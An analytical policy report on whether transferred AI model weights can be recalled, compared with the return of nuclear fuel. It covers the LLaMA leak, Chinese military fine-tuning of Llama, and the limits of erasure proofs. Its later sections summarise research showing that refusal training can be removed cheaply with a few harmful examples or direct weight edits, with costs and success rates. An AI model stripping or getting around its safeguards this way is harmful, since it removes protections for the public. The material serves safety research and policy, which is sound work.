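The Soviet Union supplied highly enriched uranium (HEU) to research reactors in its sphere of influence, and Russia takes that fuel back under a programme it runs with the United States and the IAEA. The first shipment, in August 2002, carried 48 kilograms of unused HEU from the Vinča institute near Belgrade. Since then, more than 2,000 kilograms have gone back to Russia from over a dozen countries, including Bulgaria, Ukraine, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. The United States paid for much of this work, though it had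 not supplied the fuel and had no legal claim to it.

Reliable states also return nuclear material. The United Kingdom, a nuclear-weapon state, sent nearly 700 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to the United States. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, this was the largest removal to the US that the National Nuclear Security Administration had carried out at the time.

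Much of the HEU that the United States exported will probably never return. Officials told GAO that 12,400 of the 17,500 kilograms exported were not eligible for return in 2011. More than 10,000 kilograms were in fuel from reactors in Germany, France and Japan, and no American site had an approved way to store or process that fuel. Roughly another 2,000 kilograms, mainly in EURATOM countries, were still in use or well guarded. A return clause therefore has little value unless the supplier can store or process what it gets back. US law also gives Congress a review of any arrangement to store or dispose of foreign spent fuel in the United States.

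### Russian fuel at Bushehr

Spent fuel from power reactors is a much larger problem than research-reactor fuel. A reactor of about 1,000 megawatts, a common size, discharges some 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium. Most countries that operate such reactors have no permanent place to put the spent fuel. Russia offers to supply some customers with fuel and take it back after use. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) considers this a particular attraction of Russian reactors and one reason American companies lose business to Russia.

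The best-known arrangement for returning supplied nuclear fuel covers Iran's Bushehr power plant, which Russia completed. Western governments feared that Iran would extract plutonium from the spent fuel. In February 2005, Russia agreed to supply the fuel and Iran agreed to return it after use. Deliveries began in December 2007. Iran therefore does not need to enrich uranium for the reactor or reprocess its spent fuel.

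Even with the agreement, Iran always has several years' worth of plutonium on its territory, under IAEA safeguards. Spent fuel is so hot and radioactive when it leaves a reactor that it has to cool in a pool for several years before anyone can transport it. Russia does not seem to have announced any completed return from Bushehr. If Iran expelled the inspectors, Russia would have a contractual claim to the fuel but could not reach it. Iran would still need a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium.

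Take-back of this kind works well partly because the recipient benefits from it. Spent fuel is dangerous, unpopular and expensive to store, and most governments are glad to return it. A copy of an AI model costs almost nothing to keep and remains useful, so a recipient state would have no similar reason to give it up.

### India's 1974 test

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and described it as a peaceful experiment. The plutonium formed in the fuel of CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had supplied, and India separated it in its own plant. The United States had provided the heavy water, which slows neutrons so that the reactor can run on natural uranium.

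India had promised to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, and argued that it had done so. The United States disagreed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011) cites American documents from the early 1970s in which officials interpreted the cooperation agreement as ruling out peaceful nuclear explosions. The United States had told India this before the test.

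Demanding the plutonium back would have achieved little by then, because India had used it in the explosion. Even if the whole reactor had been removed, Indian scientists would still have known how to separate plutonium and build a working device. The Congressional Research Service sees little doubt that India used its experience from 1974 in the weapons programme that led to its 1998 tests.

The US Congress responded with the 1978 law that required new agreements to include the right of return. That right now covers plutonium produced with American supplies, and a nuclear explosion triggers it whatever the state calls the device. The law also required recipients to put all their nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, which India refused to do.

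American companies built the two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, which ran on American low-enriched uranium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license further fuel. President Carter overrode it and, after a Senate vote to stop him failed 46 to 48, sent two more shipments. American exports ended after 1980, but Tarapur kept operating on fuel from France until 1995, then from China, and from Russia between 2001 and 2004. Cutting off a state's fuel puts pressure on it only if the other suppliers do the same, and here they did so late or not at all.

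India obtained gentler terms when it resumed nuclear trade with the United States in 2008. The agreement does not mention nuclear tests. Either side may end it with a year's notice, after consultations that must consider whether a changed security environment prompted the behaviour at issue. India could therefore argue that a test was a justified response to, say, a Pakistani one. A party that wants its material back must say so before the year ends or lose the right to it. This right is broader than US law requires in one respect, because it applies after any termination, not only after a test. The State Department told Congress, in a passage quoted by the Arms Control Association, that the United States could require the return of material and equipment if India tested.

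India also obtained a promise from the United States to support an Indian reserve of nuclear fuel, to guard against supply interruptions over the lifetime of the reactors. In 2008 a spokesperson for India's governing party said that such reserves would keep the reactors running even if other countries stopped supplying fuel after an Indian nuclear test. American officials replied that they had not meant the promise to shield India from the consequences of a test, and that it would no longer apply if the United States ended the agreement because of one. But fuel already in the reserve would be in India, and the United States would again have to ask for its return.

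### Libya's delay

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 and agreed to send the highly enriched uranium from its Soviet-supplied research reactor at Tajoura, near Tripoli, back to Russia. By November 2009 about 5.2 kilograms remained, in spent fuel. Workers had loaded the fuel into transport casks and a Russian cargo plane had landed to collect it when the Libyan government refused to allow the shipment, and the plane left empty.

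American diplomats described the episode in cables that WikiLeaks published in 2010. They warned that the casks were built for transport, not long storage, and that the fuel could overheat them and leak radioactive material within months. The site was also poorly guarded. Libyan officials linked the refusal to complaints about US treatment of their country, and the diplomats also mentioned the poor reception that Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, had received in New York that September. Libya released the fuel in late December after reassurances from Washington.

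By November, Russia and the United States had everything a supplier can arrange: an agreement, a precise inventory, casks, an aircraft and a plant in Russia ready to take the fuel. They still needed a permit for the aircraft to leave with it, and Gaddafi's government could use that permit to bargain over matters unrelated to uranium. The delay lasted about a month and ended well, but this case was more cooperative than most because the recipient had already decided to give up nuclear weapons.

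### Iran's refusal

Iran produced its highly enriched uranium in its own centrifuges rather than receiving it from a supplier, so no state had a right to its return, and the Russian agreement on Bushehr's fuel did not apply. The dispute is still relevant to take-back because anyone moving nuclear material out of a country faces the same practical obstacles with or without a legal claim.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. With further enrichment, this would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons. The United States later made removing the stockpile a central condition for ending the war that began in February 2026, and Russia repeatedly offered to store it.

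On 9 November 2026, a spokesperson for Iran's foreign ministry called a transfer of its enriched nuclear material "off the table", according to Tehran Times' *Iran's Big 'NO' to Transfer of Enriched Nuclear Material*. Two days later, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would not remove "a single atom of enriched nuclear material", as quoted in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). According to *Иран уведомил Россию об отказе вывозить из страны обогащенный уран*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, he added that Iran had informed Moscow and would use the uranium in nuclear-powered ships and submarines. This may be a bargaining position. Kommersant also mentions reports, attributed to unnamed sources, that the two sides could reach a preliminary deal to limit future enrichment to 3.67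 percent, which would not necessarily affect the uranium Iran already has.

Consent would not be enough by itself, because outsiders no longer know where all the uranium is. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, a Reuters summary published in The Korea Times in October 2026, reports that the head of the IAEA believes slightly more than 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 percent is in tunnels at Isfahan and some is at Natanz. That leaves up to 240 kilograms, perhaps enough for five weapons, partly at Natanz, partly destroyed and partly unaccounted for, and nobody outside Iran can establish the proportions. Iran has not declared what survived or let inspectors back into the bombed sites.

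In the balance equation, the opening stock is 440.9 kilograms, and the losses and closing stock are both unknown. If Iran changed its mind and handed over 300 kilograms, inspectors could weigh that material precisely but still wouldn't know whether the remaining 141 kilograms had been blown up or hidden. To find out, they would need Iran's permission to search the rubble and the tunnels.

Circumstances were much better in 2015, when Iran did ship out most of its enriched uranium. Under that July's nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to at most 3.67 percent, in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors had access to its declared sites and had measured the stock. On 28 December a ship left for Russia with about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and Iran received natural uranium in exchange. As with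 the Bushehr fuel, Russia did not need to force Iran to give up the material, because Iran was getting something it wanted more.

The shipment took away years of enrichment work and, for a while, greatly lengthened the time Iran would have needed to make a weapon. But the deal left Iran with a working enrichment programme and the engineers who had built it, and shipping out the uranium could not remove their knowledge of how to make more. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, the deal collapsed, and the IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuges. By June 2025 Iran had replaced the uranium it had sent to Russia with a stock much closer to weapons grade.

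## Why a copied model cannot be recalled

A state that received one copy of a model's weights may now hold one copy or fifty, and returning a copy does not reduce the number it can keep. By contrast, although inspectors have lost track of some of Iran's uranium, they know how much there was before the bombing, so every kilogram Iran hands over reduces the amount it could still be hiding.

### A return that leaves nothing missing

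To copy a file, a computer reads each number and writes it somewhere else. The original stays as it was, and the copy contains the same weights and can do the same work.

Uranium cannot multiply this way. Apart from what a reactor consumes, the total amount of U-235 stays the same when people move it, so if someone takes 5 kilograms from a store, the store holds 5 kilograms less. Inspectors can rely on a material balance only because of this.

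Suppose one state sends another an AI model. The recipient's technicians load it onto their servers and make a routine backup. Engineers adapting the model to the national language put a copy on a test machine, and a second data centre gets one in case the first loses power. After a few months of honest work, there may be a dozen copies, and perhaps no single person could list them all.

Two years later the supplier asks for the model back, and the recipient returns the drive and deletes the files it knows about. If the supplier kept accounts as it would for uranium, they would show one model received, one returned and none in stock. The accounts would balance exactly whether or not the recipient had kept a copy in a ministry safe. At a uranium plant, an exact balance would be surprising, because every measurement has some error.

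Inspectors could instead search the recipient's computers for leftover copies, but the usual method finds only exact copies. It compares hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, yet the altered model behaves almost exactly like the original. Encrypting the file also changes its hash, as does quantization, a common method that shrinks the file by storing each weight in fewer bits, with little loss of performance.

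### Fourteen minutes

Copying even a very large model takes little time. A model of 1.05 trillion weights, the size reported for Mistral Large 4 from the French developer Mistral, occupies about 1.05 terabytes at one byte per weight. Many data centres have network links that carry 10 gigabits, or 10 billion bits, per second. There are eight bits in a byte, so the copying time is:

*1.05 × 10¹² bytes × 8 = 8.4 × 10¹² bits*

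*8.4 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 840 seconds, or 14 minutes*

A portable drive that writes one gigabyte per second could copy the file in about 17 minutes. Sending it over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take just under a day. At one megabit per second, the transfer would take 97 days but would be hard to notice among a data centre's normal traffic. In any case, the recipient state operates the network and would be the one monitoring it.

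The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of U-235 as roughly enough for a bomb and calls this a "significant quantity". At 90 percent enrichment, that is about 28 kilograms of uranium metal, with a volume of less than 1.5 litres. A person could carry either the uranium or the drive out of a building, so size is not the important difference between them. Highly enriched uranium that has never been in a reactor is only mildly radioactive, but people handling it must keep it in small, separate batches because too much in one place can start a chain reaction.

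Making a second copy of the model takes another drive and another quarter of an hour, whereas producing another 25 kilograms of U-235 at 90 percent enrichment takes an enrichment plant and, if the plant leaves 0.25 percent U-235 in its waste, more than five tonnes of natural uranium.

Copying also makes theft harder to notice. Missing uranium eventually shows up in the accounts, but a developer whose weights had been copied would still have every file. According to Bengio and colleagues, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than a full uranium store would be.

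### What a proof of erasure can show

Computer scientists have developed a way to check from outside that a device has wiped its memory, called a *proof of secure erasure*. A verifier asks the device, known as the prover, to overwrite everything it has stored and to demonstrate that it has done so. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes three such protocols and proves them secure under stated assumptions.

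The simplest of these protocols has three steps:

1. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory. Random data cannot be compressed, so the device can only store all of it by overwriting what was there before.
2. The verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks of that data, one at a time.
3. The verifier checks that each answer is correct and arrived quickly enough.

Suppose a device secretly reserves a tenth of its memory for the old file. It then lacks a tenth of the random blocks, so it has a 90 percent chance of being able to answer any one question. Its chance of answering 100 questions correctly is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If the device reserves only 1 percent of its memory, the verifier needs about 1,000 questions for similar confidence.

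A dishonest device could also pass the random data to another computer, keep its old file and forward the verifier's questions. Earlier protocols ruled this out by assuming that the device was isolated during the test, for example inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues show that isolation is unnecessary if the verifier times the answers. A signal takes at least a millisecond to reach a helper 150 kilometres away and return, so a device that answers faster than that cannot be relying on a helper that far away. Sending the random data can also be slow, since filling 10 petabytes of storage over a 10-gigabit link would take about three months. In another of their protocols, the verifier sends only a short starting value, from which the device calculates the data that will fill its memory.

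Bursuc and colleagues designed their protocols for small, cheap devices that may be infected with malware, such as networked sensors. The protocols work well for an owner who wants to know whether a particular sensor is clean. A supplier state, however, wants to know whether the recipient still has the model anywhere.

Even a perfect erasure proof covers only the machines that the verifier tested, at the time of the test. In the mathematical model that Bursuc and colleagues use, the distant helper has unlimited memory. The timing check stops it from answering on the device's behalf, but it can still store whatever the device erased. A recipient state could copy the weights to a drive, wipe every server while inspectors watched, and reload the model afterward.

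Erasure proofs would be enough if the weights had never left a known set of machines, because inspectors could test each machine and be confident that the model was gone. But they could know that the weights had never left only if someone had monitored those machines and their network connections continuously since delivery. Encrypting the weights so that only approved chips could unlock them would reduce the problem, because a copied file would be useless without the key.

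### The LLaMA leak

Meta gave a model to selected recipients and lost control of it within about a week. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case rather than publishing them, and according to Fortune (2023), government organisations could also get access. This arrangement was closer to a licensed weight transfer than to an open release.

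On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan. The link led to a torrent, which lets people who download a file also share pieces of it with others, so there is no central server to shut down. An engineer confirmed that the leaked files matched Meta's official ones, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. CyberScoop reported that the model soon spread through various torrents. Someone also asked Meta to add a torrent link to its LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

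Meta tried to limit the spread. On 20 March, 17 days after the link appeared, a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a project that allegedly hosted the model or helped people download it. The notice, published as Meta (2023), alleged that most copies of the project infringed Meta's rights in the same way, so GitHub applied it to the whole network of 403 projects. Meta also asked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, to take down a page. In a post titled *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee said the company was investigating and linked to a related discussion, but someone replied that the link was already dead.

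These measures made the model harder to find, and Bengio and colleagues consider removal from hosting sites a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But they conclude that a "wholesale rollback of all existing copies" is impossible, since motivated people can still get a model that others have stored or put online elsewhere. Takedowns may also be incomplete on a single site. In November 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safety filters, and many were still there.

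Researchers and politicians have both concluded that released model weights cannot be recalled. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a Brussels think tank's report on open-weight models, write that such models "come with no undo button". In a letter to Meta's chief executive (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote that models like LLaMA, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". They asked what Meta had done to track the model's distribution and limit the damage. They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA. Stanford took Alpaca offline shortly after its release because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. Stanford could do so because it ran the chatbot itself, but the shutdown did not affect the LLaMA weights that other people already held.

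The LLaMA case is an imperfect guide to what states would do. Meta gave the model to academics, many of whom probably kept it on ordinary university computers, and the leak did little obvious harm. A government with a treaty obligation would have better security and more to lose. But the risk grows with the number of recipients, because one leak makes all the other recipients' precautions pointless. If, for illustration, each recipient had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking the weights in any year, the chance of a leak within five years would be about 10 percent with one recipient and about 87 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) with 20.

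### Llama in Chinese military research

A recipient can also break its promises without leaking anything. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, the next version of the model, for people to download under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023). Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited their use for military purposes, warfare, espionage and weapons development.

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a system for gathering and processing military intelligence. They had built it by fine-tuning a Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported the work for Reuters that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back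 of Meta's Llama*. Meta replied that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. Reuters noted that Meta had limited ways to enforce that policy because its models were public.

Other Chinese defence researchers have used Llama. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes a study at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft manufacturer, in which Llama 2 chose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second AI system made rapid adjustments. In simulations, the two systems together scored about 25 to 31 percent better on the researchers' measure of successful jamming. Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, an arms manufacturer under US sanctions, studied using Llama 2 for simulated combat forces. Cheung considers Meta's licence restrictions ineffective.

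It's less clear how much the PLA gained. ChatBIT's developers reported that it outperformed Vicuna-13B, another model derived from LLaMA, but some of their tests measured mainly how closely its wording matched reference answers. They did not say whether the PLA had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the dataset of 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved. Meta had an interest in playing down the result, but her point about the dataset is reasonable. The case is good evidence that a licence does not stop a determined user, but it does little to show that Llama made the PLA noticeably stronger.

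Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available for US national security work, although the licence barred military use, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. Meta could exempt users it favoured from the ban, but it could not stop those it opposed from using the model. Some of the licence's other terms are probably easier to enforce, such as the requirement that companies whose services have more than 700 million users ask Meta for a separate licence. These companies are few and well known, and most have assets that a court could seize.

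A supplier state has remedies that Meta lacks, including sanctions, but it would have to discover the breach first. ChatBIT became known because its developers published a paper about it, which a recipient that deliberately breached a weight licence would be unlikely to do. If the licence required the recipient to delete the model after a breach, the supplier would have to take the recipient's word that it had done so.

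### Running a copy takes chips

Using a model's weights requires hardware that can run them. When LLaMA leaked, Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing demands would be the "number one constraint" on its use, and that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version. If chips are scarce, a supplier that loses control of the weights might still have some control over what the recipient can do with them.

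The need for chips does limit large-scale use. Holding a model of 1.05 trillion weights takes at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 16 in practice, since such chips usually come in servers of eight. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per weight. At a fifth of their peak speed, 16 H100 chips would produce about 1,500 tokens per second, enough to give 150 people ten tokens per second each. At that rate, a government would need more than 500 chips to serve 5,000 officials at once. Many large models use only part of their weights for each token and would need fewer chips, but a national service would still require a substantial data centre.

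Sixteen H100 chips would be more than enough for a team of ten attackers, and the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would not require a state to declare a group of chips that small. Attackers who wanted to run thousands of AI agents in parallel would need many more chips and would be easier to notice.

The chip constraint is also weakest for states that receive the weights under licence. A recipient state needs suitable chips to use the model lawfully, and the same chips will run a copy it was supposed to delete. Anyone who obtained the file from that state might be able to rent chips. Even in 2023, the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA ran on a single data-centre chip that cost a few dollars an hour to rent. A supplier could slow the growth of unauthorised use by refusing to sell more chips, but that would not stop the use already under way.

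### Copies age

A supplier might also wait. Developers keep releasing better models, so a copy that a state refuses to return will gradually fall behind, and the supplier can withhold newer versions. How much this matters depends partly on how quickly models that anyone can download catch up with the best closed ones.

Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated this lag at 5 to 22 months depending on the task, as Özcan and colleagues report. Bengio and colleagues, using Epoch's 2025 data from 39 combined benchmarks, put it at less than a year. Benchmark scores are not the same as usefulness in practice, and the lag could grow again if the leading developers pull ahead or open-weight developers stop publishing their best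 models.

Suppose the lag is about a year, and a supplier licenses a leading model in January that the recipient leaks in June. By the following January, people may be able to download an equally capable model legally, so the leak matters mainly during the months in between. Bengio and colleagues describe this as assessing "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. They also warn that small additions can build up to a large increase in total risk. A supplier that licensed one leading model after another could justify each transfer separately, even if the transfers together made attackers considerably more capable.

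Ageing also reduces a model's commercial value more than it limits the harm the model can do. A copy falls behind newer models but keeps the abilities it has. A model that can find a flaw in a water pump's software in 2026 can still find it in 2030 if the utility hasn't repaired it. An old copy will gradually become less dangerous where defenders are improving their systems, perhaps with newer models. But if the model can give useful help with making a chemical weapon, that help will be just as useful years later, because the chemistry doesn't change.

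A state can even improve its copy of a model. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in AI capability increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power to work through a problem before answering. Some of these techniques would also work on an older model that a state had kept. ChatBIT's developers started from a model that Meta had introduced in early 2023 and published their work more than a year later, when much stronger models were available. They still considered the older model worth adapting for military use, and they could adapt it because they had the weights.

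## How refusal training is removed, and at what cost

ChatBIT's developers gave a Llama model a new skill by training it further on about 100,000 records. Researchers have used the same kind of training to remove most or all of a model's refusals of harmful requests, with a hundred examples or fewer.

### Why refusals are fragile

Refusal training leaves the knowledge from pre-training in place. It can succeed by changing little more than the opening words of an answer, because a language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, and an answer that opens with an apology almost always continues as a refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), a paper on how fine-tuning weakens safety, cites research showing that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights. It also cites evidence that further training quickly moves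 models back towards their earlier behaviour, because the pre-training data far outweigh the safety training examples.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing refusals also destroys a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For each of six models, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell the two apart. They then removed the model's refusals and applied the same classifier to the altered model. Given one harmful and one harmless request, the classifier still scored the harmful one higher 75 to 99.5 percent of the time, depending on the model and the layer, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

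Refusal training had not created this distinction. Three models without safety training separated the requests almost as well as their safety-trained versions did (91 to 94 percent, compared with 95 to 98 percent). Some of the signal may come from vocabulary, since a classifier using only the words of each request reached 83 to 85 percent.

Lee and colleagues also ran each original model alongside its altered version and copied the original's internal state into one layer of the altered one. Copying into an early layer did little, but from a certain depth onwards it restored the refusals, even though the remaining layers were still the altered model's. The fine-tuning had stopped the refusals without erasing everything they depended on.

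In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) tracked how a model loses its refusals during fine-tuning. A model's internal activity at any one layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Refusals depend on a few directions in that space. When Asif and Amiri fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on ten harmful examples, harmful requests produced less and less activity along those directions, and the directions themselves shifted. As these changes grew, the model complied with harmful requests more often. Asif and Amiri conclude that the fine-tuning damaged refusal specifically rather than causing general forgetting, which helps explain why a model can lose its refusals and keep most of its abilities.

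Because refusals depend on so little of the model, people can also remove them by editing the weights directly, without training data. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, makes this point in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

### What removal costs

The first widely cited measurements date from 2023. That year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues paid OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through a service open to ordinary customers, so the weights never left OpenAI's servers. Simon Lermen and colleagues also used a single graphics card that year to remove the refusals of the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights.

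The best recent measurements come from papers about defences, because researchers must measure how much refusal a model has lost before they can show that a defence preserves it. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 100 harmful examples each, repeated the experiment three times, and tested the fine-tuned models on harmful requests from a different source. They counted an answer as a refusal only if it was also coherent. Asif and Amiri used ten examples and three sets of test requests.

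In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had specially trained to resist it. To find the worst case, they made dozens of attempts for each pairing of model and method, then kept the most harmful model that had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A model that had answered 59 percent of the questions correctly still had to answer at least 53 percent correctly. An automated judge rated each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, according to whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was.

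| Study | Models | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues (2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples, under $0.20 | Safety behaviour largely gone |
| Lermen and colleagues (2023) | Llama 2, 70 billion weights | One graphics card, under $200 | Refusals fell to about 1% |
| Asif and Amiri | Two models, 8 and 9 billion weights | 10 harmful examples | Refusals fell to 25–33% |
| Lee and colleagues | Six models, 7 to 14 billion weights | 100 harmful examples | Refusals fell from 91–100% to 0–6% |
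| Hossain and colleagues | 21 models, up to 8 billion weights | Worst of many attempts with nine methods | Harmfulness above 0.74 out of 1 for every model |

Several of these experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of requests that both teams used, the version Meta released refused 92 to 96 percent. The model refused about 30 percent after Asif and Amiri's ten examples, and none after Lee and colleagues' hundred. The two teams scored answers differently, so the comparison is rough, but the drop is consistent with the Tech Against Terrorism test of the same model, in which the refusal score fell from 97 to about 3.

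Removing refusals also takes less skill than it used to. Journalists at the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the US broadcaster NPR that this used to be work for a senior specialist at a leading AI company, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. His company sells safety testing, so he has an interest in stressing the danger, and a $400 laptop can run only fairly small models. But the journalists' experience supports his main point that the work now takes less skill.

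The computation would be a minor expense even for a very large model. Suppose that 100 examples of 500 tokens each were enough for a model of 500 billion weights, which these experiments do not establish. At six operations per weight for each token, the training would take:

*100 × 500 × 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ = 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP*

Sixteen H100 chips, which perform about 10²² FLOP in a week, would finish the training needed to remove refusals in nine seconds. If the model needed a hundred times as much training, they would take a quarter of an hour. The main expenses are chips with enough memory to hold the model and engineers who can adapt it, and a recipient state would need both for lawful use anyway.

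### Losing refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues also reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals ("Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!"). Later studies have confirmed this in many settings.

Hossain and colleagues included harmless fine-tuning among their nine kinds of tampering. After harmless fine-tuning, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights had an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attacks. For both scores, they kept the most harmful result of many attempts, so a typical fine-tuning project would probably do less damage than 0.35 suggests.

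The effect can be much larger with some kinds of harmless data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports tests on three models that accept spoken requests. Fewer than 10 percent of harmful requests succeeded before fine-tuning, and as many as 87 percent did afterwards, even though the training data contained nothing harmful. The researchers had specially filtered the data, so 87 percent is a worst case. Still, a ministry could not rule out the problem just by checking its training data for harmful material.

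A health ministry that adapted a licensed model to local medical practice might not notice that the model's refusals had weakened if it tested them only with plainly worded harmful requests. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, examined a version of Llama 2 that other people had fine-tuned on medical data. It refused all 100 plainly worded harmful requests. In a harder test, which interfered with the way the model chose its words, about 18 percent of the requests got a harmful answer. When an automated program searched for wording that would get past the refusals, 31 percent did. Some of these attempts would probably have worked on the original model too.

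Fine-tuners can help preserve a model's refusals by constraining the fine-tuning itself. With Asif and Amiri's method, two models still refused at least 97 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the same ten harmful examples. This protects a model only if the person doing the fine-tuning chooses to use the method. A supplier could reasonably ask a cooperative recipient to do so, but asking would not stop a recipient that wanted to remove the refusals.

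Accidental loss of refusal training also complicates enforcement. If a supplier learned that a recipient's medical model answered some requests it should have refused, the model's answers alone would often not be enough to tell whether the cause was a deliberate breach or carelessness.

### Thousands of stripped models

Models stripped of their refusal training are easy to find. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose weights had been edited directly, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May. Stokel-Walker's figure for July, more than 6,500 models, suggests the number was still growing.

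*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), the first large study of open-weight models with altered safeguards, examined 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face, but that figure is not a count of stripped models. The developer of one program for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Nobody seems to have checked these figures independently. Downloads overstate the number of users, because one person may download the same model several times. A single stripped model can also appear in several repositories, for instance in different compressed sizes.

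Hugging Face can restrict access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, but Stokel-Walker found many stripped models still available in November. Deciding which ones to remove is difficult because stripped models also have lawful uses. Schwartz mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a researcher at an American counterterrorism centre said that police might use one to simulate possible attacks.

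The developer of the removal program objects to the safeguards. He argues that a handful of companies now decide what an AI model may say, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He told NPR that he was working to keep his program available if sites such as Hugging Face removed the models stripped of their safeguards. His argument has some force for states too, since a recipient government might ask why the supplier's own police and intelligence services should have a less restricted model than it does.

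If one recipient leaked the weights, the supplier would have to assume that a version without safeguards would be circulating within a week or so. The same developer said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, and Hadley reports that people have removed them from large open-weight models within days.

### What refusal rates leave out

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than those a state would want to license. In a preliminary check, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models on harmful data. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights then scored 0.86 for harmfulness, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-weight Qwen model, and a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight Llama model. The larger models were no harder to alter in this range, although the team tried only one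 or two of its nine methods on them.

There is less evidence for the largest models. Hadley writes that researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, but that the process is uncertain at that scale. In July 2026 nobody outside the developers knew whether it would work on the newest large models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 that month. British and American government evaluators had already tested the version on Moonshot's own servers and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write programs that exploit software flaws. An attacker might therefore have little refusal training to remove for such requests.

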